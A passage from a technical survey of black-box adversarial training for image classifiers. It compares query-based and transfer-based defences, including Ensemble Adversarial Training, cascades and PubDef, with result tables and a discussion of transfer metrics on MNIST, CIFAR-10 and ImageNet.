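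Alzantot and Srivastava (2018), in *GenAttack*, search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of altered images and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. They report that it needs about 2,126 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST and 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap probably arises because ZOO looks for the smallest change that fools the network. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that such attacks need many more queries than attacks that only have to keep the change within a limit.

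Random search is also useful for adversarial training because it is less sensitive to gradient masking than finite differences are. A finite difference measures the same slope as the exact gradient, so a model that learns to distort its gradients also weakens the estimates. Andriushchenko and colleagues count finite-difference attacks among those that gradient masking affects. Square Attack, a random search method, compares images that differ by 2ε across a whole square, so a distortion very close to the image matters much less.

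The low query counts, however, come from networks with no defence. If a CIFAR-10 network were as easy to fool as that ResNet-50, one epoch would take about 3.7 million queries, or about three and a half times as much computation as PGD. But training should make the network harder to fool, and the search uses its full query limit on every image where it fails. Once it fails on half of the training images, a limit of 10,000 queries means 250 million queries per epoch for those images alone. Against PGD-trained MNIST networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per run and up to 50 runs, for a total of up to a million queries per image.

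A developer could set a much lower limit and train on the best image found so far, even if it does not yet fool the network. Square Attack always has such an image because it tracks the margin. The developer could also let the attack continue after its first success, which would bring the example closer to the worst case.

### Few experiments train on the results

Apart from MRobust, no published experiment on MNIST or CIFAR-10 seems to train a classifier on adversarial examples made through queries and report how robust it became. This is largely because making examples through queries takes much more computation than using the input gradient, which most developers can get directly.

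The closest theory comes from Liu and colleagues (their first author, Sijia Liu, is not the Liu of MRobust). Their method, ZO-Min-Max, alternates one step on the outer minimisation with one step on the inner maximisation, and estimates the missing gradients with random directions. They prove that its error is at most of the order of

$$\frac1T+\frac1b+\frac dq$$

after T iterations with batches of b examples. Only the first term shrinks as training goes on. The term d/q stays until the developer pays for more directions, so the method settles near a solution rather than at one.

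The proof doesn't carry over to image classifiers. It assumes that the inner problem has a single, well-rounded peak, but a neural network's loss can have many peaks within the perturbation budget. It also covers only problems where the outer gradient or both gradients are missing, whereas black-box adversarial training normally lacks only the inner gradient.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on attacks. In one experiment, they looked for a single perturbation that would fool two ImageNet networks on 40 photographs from two classes. Using ten random directions per step gave a slightly weaker result than using exact gradients. In the other, they corrupted 15% of the training data of a logistic regression model, and its test accuracy fell from 94% to below 70%. They did not train a robust classifier in either experiment.

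*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) presents an estimator called ZoAR and tests it by attacking a convolutional MNIST network. With one of the two update rules tried, ZoAR needed about a sixth as many iterations as the ordinary random-direction estimator. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) also attacks an MNIST network, using one perturbation for many images of the same class. Better estimators would reduce the number of queries needed for query-based training, but a sixth of 2.15 billion queries per epoch is still about 360 million.

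### When the defender can only send queries

A defender who can't retrain the classifier, such as a hospital using another company's diagnostic model, can still process images before sending them. *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, by Yimeng Zhang and colleagues, trains a second network, called a denoiser, to clean each image first.

The defence builds on randomised smoothing. The defender adds different random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If one class wins clearly, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the result. This size is an ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. By the usual formula, a class then needs about 69% of the votes for a guaranteed radius of 0.25, and about 84% for a radius of 0.5.

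Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so the denoiser is necessary. Its training loss has two parts. The first measures how far the cleaned image is from the original, and the defender can compute it without the classifier. The second measures how far the classifier's output on the cleaned image is from its output on the original. To reduce the second part, the defender needs to know how the classifier's output changes with each of the cleaned image's 3,072 values, and can learn this only through queries.

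Zhang and colleagues make this affordable with an autoencoder, a network whose first half (the encoder) compresses an image to a short list of numbers and whose second half (the decoder) rebuilds the image from the list. For CIFAR-10, the list has 192 numbers. They first train the autoencoder to reproduce ordinary images and then freeze the decoder. After that, each training step runs as follows:

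1. Add random noise to a training image, clean it with the denoiser, and compress it to 192 numbers with the encoder.
2. Rebuild the image with the decoder, send it to the classifier, and compute the loss from the classifier's answer.
3. Raise each of the 192 numbers in turn by 0.005, rebuild the image, and query the classifier again. This gives a forward difference for every number, for 193 queries in all.
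4. Pass these slopes back through the encoder and the denoiser by ordinary backpropagation, and update the weights of both. The defender owns these two networks, so their gradients are available.

The classifier itself never changes. The table gives results for a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR-10. Each entry is the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at the given radius, and radius 0 means plain accuracy.

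| How the denoiser gets its gradients | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, no autoencoder | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 | 11.87 |
| Exact gradients, autoencoder | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |
| 192 random directions, no autoencoder | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 | 0.30 |
| 20 random directions, autoencoder | 42.72 | 29.57 | 17.85 | 8.52 |
| 192 random directions, autoencoder | 63.13 | 45.69 | 27.84 | 10.89 |
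| Each of the 192 numbers in turn, autoencoder | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |

Without the autoencoder, random directions lose 27 points of plain accuracy compared with exact gradients, and most of the guaranteed accuracy. This is the noise problem from the earlier calculation, seen in a real training run. When the autoencoder compresses the image, 20 random directions give higher guaranteed accuracy than 192 without it at every radius above zero. Changing the compressed numbers one at a time, instead of in random directions, adds nine points of guaranteed accuracy at radius 0.25 for the same number of queries.

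The best query-trained denoiser, which uses an autoencoder, scores two to four points lower than one trained with exact gradients and an autoencoder. It beats the denoiser trained with exact gradients and no autoencoder, but that comparison is less fair because the autoencoder also helps when exact gradients are available. On STL-10, which has larger images and far fewer labelled examples, the gap between the two denoisers with autoencoders is about eight points at every radius.

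We can't compare these numbers with those for PGD training. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far beyond the largest radius in the table. A guarantee at radius 0.25 covers changing every value by only about 1.15/255. The denoiser also trains on random noise rather than adversarial examples, so this is a different defence from black-box adversarial training. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues tested only a network that reconstructs images, not a classifier.

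At 193 queries per image, one epoch takes 9.65 million queries, less than half a percent of the number PGD with central differences needs, because the defender estimates one gradient per image and does not search for a worst case. Training from scratch took 600 epochs, or about 5.8 billion queries. Zhang and colleagues report 29 minutes per epoch on one graphics processor, against one minute with exact gradients, so the whole run would take about 12 days. They could query their own copy of the classifier freely, but a customer who paid, say, a dollar per thousand queries would owe 5.8 million dollars. Starting from a denoiser already trained to remove noise cuts the remaining training to 200 epochs but lowers plain accuracy from 72% to 60%.

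A follow-up, *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023), redesigns the denoiser to reduce noise in the gradient estimates. It reports that random directions then work on the full image without an autoencoder, and claims the best certified results for this kind of defence.

A defender can also avoid the queries by training the protective network on other classifiers. In *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) train an autoencoder against PGD using the gradients of their own classifiers, then place it in front of a classifier that was not used in training. On MNIST, this raised the new classifier's accuracy under PGD attack by up to 85 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the protection did not transfer to a new classifier, which they attribute to the greater complexity of the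 images.

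## Training on examples transferred from other models

A developer who already has other classifiers for the same task can compute adversarial examples on them, using ordinary gradients, and train a new classifier on those examples. This takes far less computation than finding examples through queries, and it does not use the new classifier's input gradient. Tramèr and colleagues originally used examples from other models to prevent the gradient masking they had found in models trained on one-step attacks such as FGSM, rather than to save computation.

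### Two ways to reach a low training loss

FGSM training replaces the worst permitted image in the min-max objective with the image that a single gradient step produces, written $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ below. The developer hopes to reach a model for which

$$L(\theta,x_{\mathrm{FGSM}},y)\;\approx\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\;\approx\;0 .$$

The single step then finds nearly the worst image, and even that image has a low loss, so the model is robust. But training can also arrive at a model for which

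$$L(\theta,x_{\mathrm{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y) .$$

Adversarial training can produce a model for which a single-step attack finds only easy images, even though much harder ones exist within the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. Training measures the loss only on the images the attack finds, so the loss can be as low for this model as for a robust one.

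A small irregularity in the loss is enough to cause the problem. Suppose that the loss depends on a shift δ in a single pixel, with a budget of 0.3, as follows:

$$L(\delta)=1+2\delta-4\delta\,e^{-(\delta/0.05)^2}.$$

Without the last term, the loss is a straight line, and FGSM raises the pixel by 0.3 to reach the maximum loss of 1.6. The last term never changes the loss by more than 0.09, but it changes the slope at the original image from 2 to −2. FGSM therefore lowers the pixel by 0.3 and reaches a loss of 0.4, below the original image's loss of 1. The worst permitted image still has a loss of 1.6, so the model is no more robust than before.

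Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. They compared the loss FGSM reached with that of a strong many-step attack, which they used in place of the unknown maximum. The table gives FGSM's loss as a share of the stronger attack's.

| Architecture | After ordinary training | After FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 17% | 0% |
| B (convolutional, drops some input pixels at random) | 25% | 8% |
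| B without the random dropping | 23% | 1% |
| C (convolutional, different activation function) | 25% | 0% |
| D (fully connected) | 49% | 16% |

Even 17% had been enough for FGSM to fool the ordinary network A on 64.7% of test images. After FGSM training, it fooled the network on 2.2%. Network D kept a higher share than the others, probably because it is close to linear, and a single step works well on a linear model. Training for network B drops a random fifth of the input pixels at each step, which presumably makes the perturbations it trains on more varied.

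Errors on transferred images show that the gradients had become misleading. After FGSM training, network C misclassified 3.7% of the FGSM images made with its own gradient but 29.3% of those made on an ordinary network of architecture B, so an attacker with no access to C caused nearly eight times as many errors as one who used its gradient. Taking a random step before computing the gradient also raised the error to 17.1%. This suggests that the distortion is mostly close to the original image, as in the one-pixel example, where a step of 0.15 in either direction reaches a point with the correct slope.

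This fault differs from ordinary overfitting. A network that had only memorised what FGSM images look like would still have a useful gradient, and FGSM images made on it would still fool other networks. Tramèr and colleagues found on ImageNet that one-step images made on adversarially trained networks fooled other networks, including undefended ones, less often. The gradients had not vanished, and in one large network they were larger on average after adversarial training, so the loss had become more sharply curved near the images.

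### How Ensemble Adversarial Training works

Ensemble Adversarial Training takes some of its examples from models that no longer change. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Train one or more ordinary models for the same task and freeze their weights.
2. Draw a batch of training images and pick a source model at random. The source is either one of the frozen models or the new model itself.
3. Make one-step adversarial examples on that source for part of the batch, and leave the other images unaltered. In the ImageNet experiments, half of each batch was adversarial.
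4. Update the new model's weights on the mixed batch, and return to step 2.

With three frozen models, about a quarter of the batches still use the new model's own input gradient. The method therefore mixes black-box and ordinary adversarial training, although a developer could leave the new model out of the rotation.

Training on examples from a frozen model removes the incentive to distort the gradient, because the new model can reduce its loss on them only by classifying them correctly. In the one-pixel example, a frozen model with a straight-line loss would produce an adversarial image with the pixel raised by 0.3. The new model's loss on that image is 1.6, and an irregularity around the original pixel value does not reduce it.

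Training on transferred examples only partly fixes the problem, because some batches are still made on the new model, which can lower its loss on them by distorting its loss surface. On ImageNet, one-step adversarial training had reduced the one-step attack's share of the maximum loss from 19% to 7% for one architecture. The share rose to 13% with two frozen source models added and to 18% with three.

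Freezing the source models also lets the developer compute their gradients for the whole training set in advance. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the models in memory, which forced them to use smaller batches. Training took 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the earlier one-step method.

### What the generalisation bound leaves open

Since frozen sources do not adapt to the new model, a developer needs a reason to expect that robustness to attacks generated from them will carry over to other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues take one from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models trained on some data distributions and then applied to a different one. Each frozen source $i$ produces a distribution of altered images $\mathcal A_i$, and a future attacker produces another, $\mathcal A^*$.

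Their theorem covers the simplified case in which the model trains only on images from $k$ frozen sources, with equal numbers from each and $N$ in total. With probability at least $1-p$, every model $h$ in the family $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat R(h)-R^*(h)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{disc}(\mathcal A_{\mathrm{train}},\mathcal A^*)+2\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal H)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right).$$

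$\hat R(h)$ is the average loss on the training attacks, and $R^*(h)$ is the expected loss on the future attack. The two losses differ by at most the discrepancy between the attacks, plus a term for how flexible the model family is and a term for sampling error. The last two terms shrink as the number of training images grows.

The discrepancy does not shrink with more data. Its definition compares how often two models agree:

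$$\mathrm{disc}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{\mathcal A_i}[h_1(x')=h_2(x')]-\Pr_{\mathcal A^*}[h_1(x')=h_2(x')]\Big| .$$

Suppose the training examples come from one frozen source model, and two networks in the family give the same label to 95% of its images but to only 60% of the future attacker's. The discrepancy is then at least 0.35. If the loss counts mistakes, the bound allows the error on the future attack to exceed the training error by at least 35 percentage points.

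The developer cannot calculate this term because it depends on an attack that nobody has made yet. In Tramèr and colleagues' informal description, the future attacker must not be "much stronger", on average, than the frozen sources. An attacker who knows the defence can look for an attack that violates this condition.

The supremum makes the condition even stricter because it is set by the pair of models with the widest gap. A large family of networks may contain two that agree on every training attack and disagree on almost every image from the new attack. The discrepancy would then be close to 1, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee even if the trained model were robust. Tramèr and colleagues do not estimate the discrepancy for any pair of real attacks, so the support for their method comes from experiments.

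### Results on MNIST and ImageNet

For each of the four MNIST architectures, Tramèr and colleagues trained one network with FGSM alone, one with a frozen source of the same architecture, and one with three frozen sources of different architectures. They then attacked each of these networks with images made on four newly trained ordinary networks, one of each architecture. They made the images with FGSM, a many-step version of FGSM, and PGD, which gave 12 transfer attacks. The table shows the highest error among the 12 at ε = 0.3, with the average in brackets.

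| Architecture | FGSM training alone | One frozen source | Three frozen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% (7.7%) | 6.6% (5.2%) | 6.5% (4.3%) |
| B | 8.9% (5.5%) | 6.8% (5.3%) | 8.8% (5.1%) |
| C | 29.3% (18.7%) | 17.2% (10.7%) | 14.5% (8.4%) |
| D | 32.5% (23.5%) | 38.6% (28.0%) | 29.8% (15.6%) |

Training on examples from three sources halved model C's worst error but raised its error on clean images from 1.0% to 1.4%. Model B improved little, which Tramèr and colleagues expected because FGSM training had distorted its gradients less.

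The paper names B as the only exception to the general improvement, but D's average and worst-case errors also rose with one frozen source. That source was another fully connected network, and its perturbations probably differ from those of the convolutional networks that supplied most of the test attacks. With three sources, D's average error was well below its average with FGSM training alone, though its worst-case error fell by less than three points. For this architecture, the variety of the sources mattered more than having a frozen source at all.

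MNIST classifiers are also unusually easy to defend. In an average digit, only 6% of pixels have values between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes almost any change of up to 0.3. With this rounding step, an ordinary network with no adversarial training had an error of at most 11.4% under a many-step white-box attack. Error rates of 6% to 15% on transferred images are therefore a modest achievement on this dataset.

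One large ImageNet network trained with Ensemble Adversarial Training had a worst-case error of 27.0% on transferred attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/256, compared with 34.5% after one-step adversarial training and 44.4% with no defence. The version trained with Ensemble Adversarial Training placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition for defences against transfer attacks.

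### Cascades: taking examples from defended models

Ensemble Adversarial Training uses undefended networks as its frozen sources, but an attacker can use a defended one. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay tested the effect of this choice on CIFAR-10 in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017). They made adversarial examples by repeating FGSM in small steps, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and transferred them between 20-layer networks.

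| Target network | Accuracy, source undefended | Accuracy, source one-step-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| One-step-trained | 55.8% | 28.5% |

The attacks transferred best between networks trained in the same way. A developer who tests a defended network only with attacks from ordinary networks will therefore overestimate its robustness.

Na and colleagues proposed cascade adversarial training. They first train a defended network and freeze it, then use it to make many-step adversarial examples at every perturbation budget from 1/255 to 16/255. A second network trains on these examples together with one-step examples made on itself. Both networks start from the same initial weights because attacks transfer better between such networks, which makes the first network's examples stronger against the second.

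An additional similarity loss penalises the distance between the network's last internal representation of a clean image and that of its altered copy, which pushes the network to process the two in the same way.

The main comparison used 110-layer networks, each attacked with examples from seven separately trained sources, including networks trained with each of the competing defences. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

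| Training method | Clean images | Attack from an ordinary network | Worst of the seven sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step only | 92.3% | 70.5% | 27.9% |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 77.9% | 54.7% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Ensemble with similarity loss | 91.3% | 78.2% | 67.7% |
| Cascade with similarity loss | 91.5% | 71.9% | 63.9% |

The one-step-trained network looks fairly robust to adversarial examples generated on an ordinary network, with 70.5% accuracy, but it loses more than 40 points when the examples are generated on an ensemble-trained network. Training on examples transferred from other models doubles its worst-case accuracy.

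It matters much less whether those examples come from ordinary or defended networks. The plain cascade beats the plain ensemble by less than two points, and with the similarity loss the ensemble does better. The cascade network also has the opposite weakness, doing worst on examples from the ordinary network, a type of source it never trained on. Na and colleagues suggest using ordinary and defended sources together. On MNIST, they tested only the similarity loss, and only against white-box attacks.

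### A cascade of attacks on a proxy

Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018), in *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, use "cascade" for a sequence of attacks instead of a sequence of sources. The assumed attacker sends images to the target, records its answers, and trains a proxy model to imitate it. Before any attack, the defender trains a proxy in the same way, makes adversarial examples on it, and adds them to the target's training data.

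Training uses four attacks in turn, starting with FGSM and ending with PGD, and each stage continues from the previous stage's weights. At each later stage, 80% of the altered images come from the current attack and the rest from earlier attacks, to keep the network resistant to those as well. For the test, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues train a second proxy with the same architecture and data as the first, and transfer attacks from it to the finished network. The error rates below are from this test.

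| Training | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 81.9% | 66.9% | 44.6% |
| FGSM examples from the proxy | 17.2% | 25.1% | 65.4% | 43.7% |
| PGD examples from the proxy | 52.6% | 21.3% | 65.6% | 43.6% |
| All four attacks in sequence | 18.2% | 20.8% | 59.2% | 41.3% |

The MNIST budget was 0.1 for FGSM and 0.3 for PGD, and the CIFAR-10 budget was 0.06 for FGSM and 0.03 for PGD. On MNIST, transferred examples helped greatly, but the sequence reduced the error by an average of only 0.45 percentage points compared with the best single-attack training for each of the four attacks. Its main benefit is that one network resists all four, whereas a network trained only on PGD examples still misclassified more than half of the FGSM images.

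On CIFAR-10, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues give the average gain as 2.7 points, though their table of results implies 3.1. More surprisingly, training on FGSM examples from the proxy lowered the error on FGSM images from a near-identical proxy by only 1.5 points, which they do not explain. The proxies were trained on other image collections, scaled down to CIFAR-10 size, and misclassified 17.1% of clean test images, so their adversarial examples may have been poor training material for the target.

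### Collaborative multi-task training

In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) also try to stop attacks transferred from a substitute model, but they generate their training examples with the defended network's own gradient, so their method is not black-box adversarial training. It is still a useful comparison because they report accuracy against transferred attacks on both datasets.

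The defence gives the network a second output and pairs every class with another class. To find the pairs, the developer attacks an ordinary network with FGSM, averages its predicted probabilities over the adversarial images of each class, and pairs that class with the one that has the lowest average. For example, if 0 has the lowest average probability for adversarial images of a 7, then 7 pairs with 0. The first output learns to give the true class for both clean and adversarial images. The second learns to give the paired class for clean images and to avoid it for adversarial ones. When the two outputs do not form a valid pair, the system rejects the image.

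Wang and colleagues generated the attacks on substitute models trained on the same data as the target, using ε = 0.1 for both FGSM and its iterative version. The table shows how often the first output was correct, without counting rejections.

| Transferred attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.3% | 96.2% | 61.6% | 68.6% |
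| Many-step FGSM | 35.4% | 95.8% | 50.2% | 62.5% |
| DeepFool (smallest change that works) | 34.1% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| JSMA (changes the most influential pixels) | 40.8% | 91.3% | 11.7% | 52.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, high confidence | 12.6% | 12.6% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

The last attack continues past the decision boundary until the substitute is very confident in the wrong class, which requires a larger change to the image. The training gave almost no protection against these images, and Wang and colleagues rely on the rejection rule for them. The rule caught more than 80% of them on MNIST and more than 95% on CIFAR-10, while wrongly rejecting 0.09% and 3.92% of clean images, respectively.

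The experiments do not include a network with the same adversarial training but no label pairs. The gains in the first four rows may therefore come from ordinary adversarial training, which makes up most of the loss function. The experiments also show the limits of training on examples near the decision boundary, whichever model they come from.

### PubDef: choosing sources from public models

By 2023, attackers could download many trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from websites instead of training a substitute. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence designed to stop attackers who use only these public models. Such attackers know the public models completely, but they cannot train or adjust a network or send the target the long series of queries that a query attack needs.

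The attacker then has a finite list of options, each consisting of a public model and an attack algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the choice as a game. In a small version with four public models and PGD as the only algorithm, the defender first trains four separate networks, one for each public model, and picks among them at random with optimal probabilities. If the attacker also plays optimally, the defender classifies 73.0% of the altered images correctly. A single network trained on examples from all four public models classified between 90.4% and 96.3% correctly, depending on which model the attacker used.

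PubDef is a single network trained on the sum of two losses, one on the clean image and one on an adversarial image transferred from a source model. The CIFAR-10 version picks the source model at random at each training step. Unlike Ensemble Adversarial Training, PubDef never uses the input gradient of the network being trained, so it is black-box adversarial training in the strict sense.

Training on every public model would take a lot of computation, so the defender has to select a few. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a source had been trained mattered more than its architecture, and they sort public models into four groups:

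- ordinary models;
- models adversarially trained against changes with a limited ℓ∞ norm;
- models adversarially trained against changes with a limited ℓ2 norm;
- models trained to withstand image corruption.

The defender takes the most robust model from each of the last three groups and any model from the first. They train a network on adversarial examples from these four models, then attack it with examples from all the public models. They replace a source model if another in its group produces more successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, no replacement was necessary.

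For the evaluation, Sitawarin and colleagues ran 11 attack algorithms on each of 24 public models, giving 264 transfer attacks. They report accuracy under the most successful attack. DVERGE and TRS, two earlier defences in the comparison, train several networks to have different weaknesses, so that an attack on one fails on the others.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Worst of 264 transfer attacks |
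|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Best public adversarially trained model of the same architecture | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |

PubDef loses almost no accuracy on clean images, and under transferred attacks it is nearly 20 points more accurate than the best model trained on attacks computed from its own gradients. It was trained only against PGD attacks from the four chosen source models. Its accuracy was 90.3% against those attacks and at most 1.7 points lower against the other 260. Attacks made on several public models at once were no more effective than the best attack from a single model.

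Ablation experiments, which repeat the training with one part missing, support the choice of groups. Worst-case accuracy fell to 83.4% without the ordinary source, 80.6% without the ℓ∞ source, 60.1% without the ℓ2 source, and 56.9% without the corruption-trained source. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised worst-case accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Picking one source at random from each group gave 77.3% on average, so the particular models matter as well as the groups.

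The method also takes fairly little compute, because the defender makes all the adversarial examples before training starts. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that making four versions of each image on each of four sources takes as long as 16 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, and that each PubDef epoch takes a fifth as long as an epoch of adversarial training. By that estimate, the 200 epochs of the CIFAR-10 run, including the time to make the examples, take as long as 56 epochs of adversarial training.

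*PubDef: Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* suggests that PubDef may generalise so well because transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the permitted space. In three randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among perturbations within each of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each group had four models and 11 algorithms, and its 44 perturbations could not have spanned more than 44 directions. Perturbations from different ordinary models hardly resembled each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction), yet training on one ordinary source model was enough to protect against the whole group.

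### Which sources produce the strongest attacks

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) bears on the choice of source models, although it does not propose a defence of this kind. It compares attacks generated on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using 36 convolutional and transformer models, and finds that attacks from the adversarially trained networks transfer much better. Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite for one-step adversarial training, perhaps because its distorted gradients produce weak attacks, whereas stronger adversarial training leaves the gradients intact. The newer result supports PubDef's use of adversarially trained sources, and it means that publishing a robust model can help attackers fool other models.

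*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests whether, among defended models, the more robust ones are better sources of transferred attacks. It ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and transfers nine kinds of attack from representative models to the others. The correlation between a source's robustness and the success of its attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. PubDef's rule of starting with the most robust model in a group may therefore be no better than starting with another. The later step, in which the defender tests every public model and replaces a source if necessary, better justifies the final selection.

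### Attackers who train their own source

PubDef fails completely against white-box attacks, so its owner has to keep the weights secret. But the method and the four source models are public, so an attacker with suitable images could still train a second PubDef network and make adversarial examples on it.

Na and colleagues found that their adversarial examples transferred best between networks with the same kind of training, which suggests that examples from another PubDef network would make a strong attack. The non-interactive black-box attacker defined by Tramèr and colleagues could readily carry it out, since this attacker knows the training algorithm and can train models. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker with a privately trained source model might get past their defence, but they exclude such attackers from the start, and none of the 264 attacks came from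 another PubDef network. The 88.6% accuracy therefore applies to attackers who download their source models, and accuracy against those who train their own could be much lower.

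## Measuring transfer between models of different sizes

PubDef's accuracy of 88.6% is measured on every test image, including any on which an attack failed against its own source model. Other papers count only the images that fooled the source model, which can give a very different figure for the same attack. Comparisons between small and large networks need particular care, because larger networks usually make fewer mistakes on unaltered images too.

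### Four measures for the same 1,000 images

In a transfer experiment, researchers alter $N$ labelled images and give the results, $x_i'$, to the target model $f_T$. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, measure how often the target gives a wrong label:

$$E=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f_T(x_i')\neq y_i\big].$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the target model misclassifies the image and 0 otherwise, so $E$ is the model's error rate on all transferred images. Transfer accuracy is $1-E$.

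The transfer rate leaves out images on which the attack failed against the source. If $F$ is the set of images that the source classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the transfer rate is

$$R=\frac1{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\mathbf 1\big[f_T(x_i')\neq y_i\big].$$

Liu and Lomuscio's robustness transferability (RT) is one minus the attack success rate on the target model, so its value depends on which images are used to calculate that rate.

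Suppose that a source model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and that an attack then fools it on 400 of those.

| Source model's answers | Images | Target wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack, wrong after it | 400 | 200 |
| Right both times | 550 | 40 |
| Wrong before the attack | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 |

The four measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
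|---|---|---|
| Error on all transferred images | 270 / 1,000 | 27% |
| Transfer rate | 200 / 400 | 50% |
| Transfer accuracy | 730 / 1,000 | 73% |
| RT, if success means any error | 1 − 0.27 | 0.73 |
| RT, if success counts only where the source was fooled | 1 − 0.50 | 0.50 |

The attack may not have caused all of the target's 270 errors. Suppose the target had misclassified 100 of the original images and still gets 90 of those wrong. The attack then caused only 180 errors among the 900 images that the target had classified correctly, which gives a success rate of 20% and an RT of 0.80. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) instead counts every change in the target's prediction as a success, even a change from a wrong class to the right one.

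The choice of measure can also change which attack looks better. Suppose a stronger attack fools the source on 940 of the 950 images. The target misclassifies 235 of those 940, none of the other 10, and 30 of the 50 that the source had already got wrong. The target's error is 26.5%, almost the same as before, but the transfer rate has halved to 25%.

### Transfer rate and error rate on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report both measures for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255. The table shows attacks made on network A and transferred to network B. Both networks are copies of Inception v3, a large convolutional network, trained from different random starting weights.

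| Attack | Error of A | Transfer rate from A to B | Error of B on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Many-step FGSM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that one-step attacks are best for attacking an unknown model. Across the twelve pairs of different networks they tested, FGSM beat many-step FGSM by 10 to 21 percentage points in transfer rate, which is much stronger evidence than its lead of 1 to 10 points in error on all images. The lead is smaller on all images because many-step FGSM fools the source network more often, even though a smaller share of those successes transfers.

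In the last row, the error rate makes the attack look more than twice as effective as the transfer rate does. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of unaltered photographs, and B's 32% error rate includes those mistakes, so the attack probably added only about ten percentage points.

An attacker who tests every altered image on the source model first, and sends only those that fool it, can expect to succeed at the transfer rate. One who has to alter every image, or doesn't check them first, can expect to succeed at the error rate. To know how well a classifier will withstand the second kind of attack, a developer needs its transfer accuracy as well as its accuracy on clean images.

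A larger budget helps an attacker who already fools the source almost every time, because it raises the transfer rate. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%.

### Reading a table of sources and targets

Papers usually present transfer results in a grid of source models against target models, but they differ in layout and in what they measure. Kurakin and colleagues and Wu and colleagues put the source models in the rows and report the attack's success, so high numbers are bad for the defender. Mądry and colleagues put the target models in the rows and report accuracy, so high numbers are good for the defender. Each column of their grid shows the same attack against different targets.

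The diagonal of a transfer table, where source and target have the same name, causes the most confusion. It can show a white-box attack on a single network or a transfer attack between two networks trained separately in the same way. Kurakin and colleagues use the same network as source and target, so the transfer rate on their diagonal is 100% by definition. Wu and colleagues leave the diagonal blank, and Mądry and colleagues use an independently trained copy.

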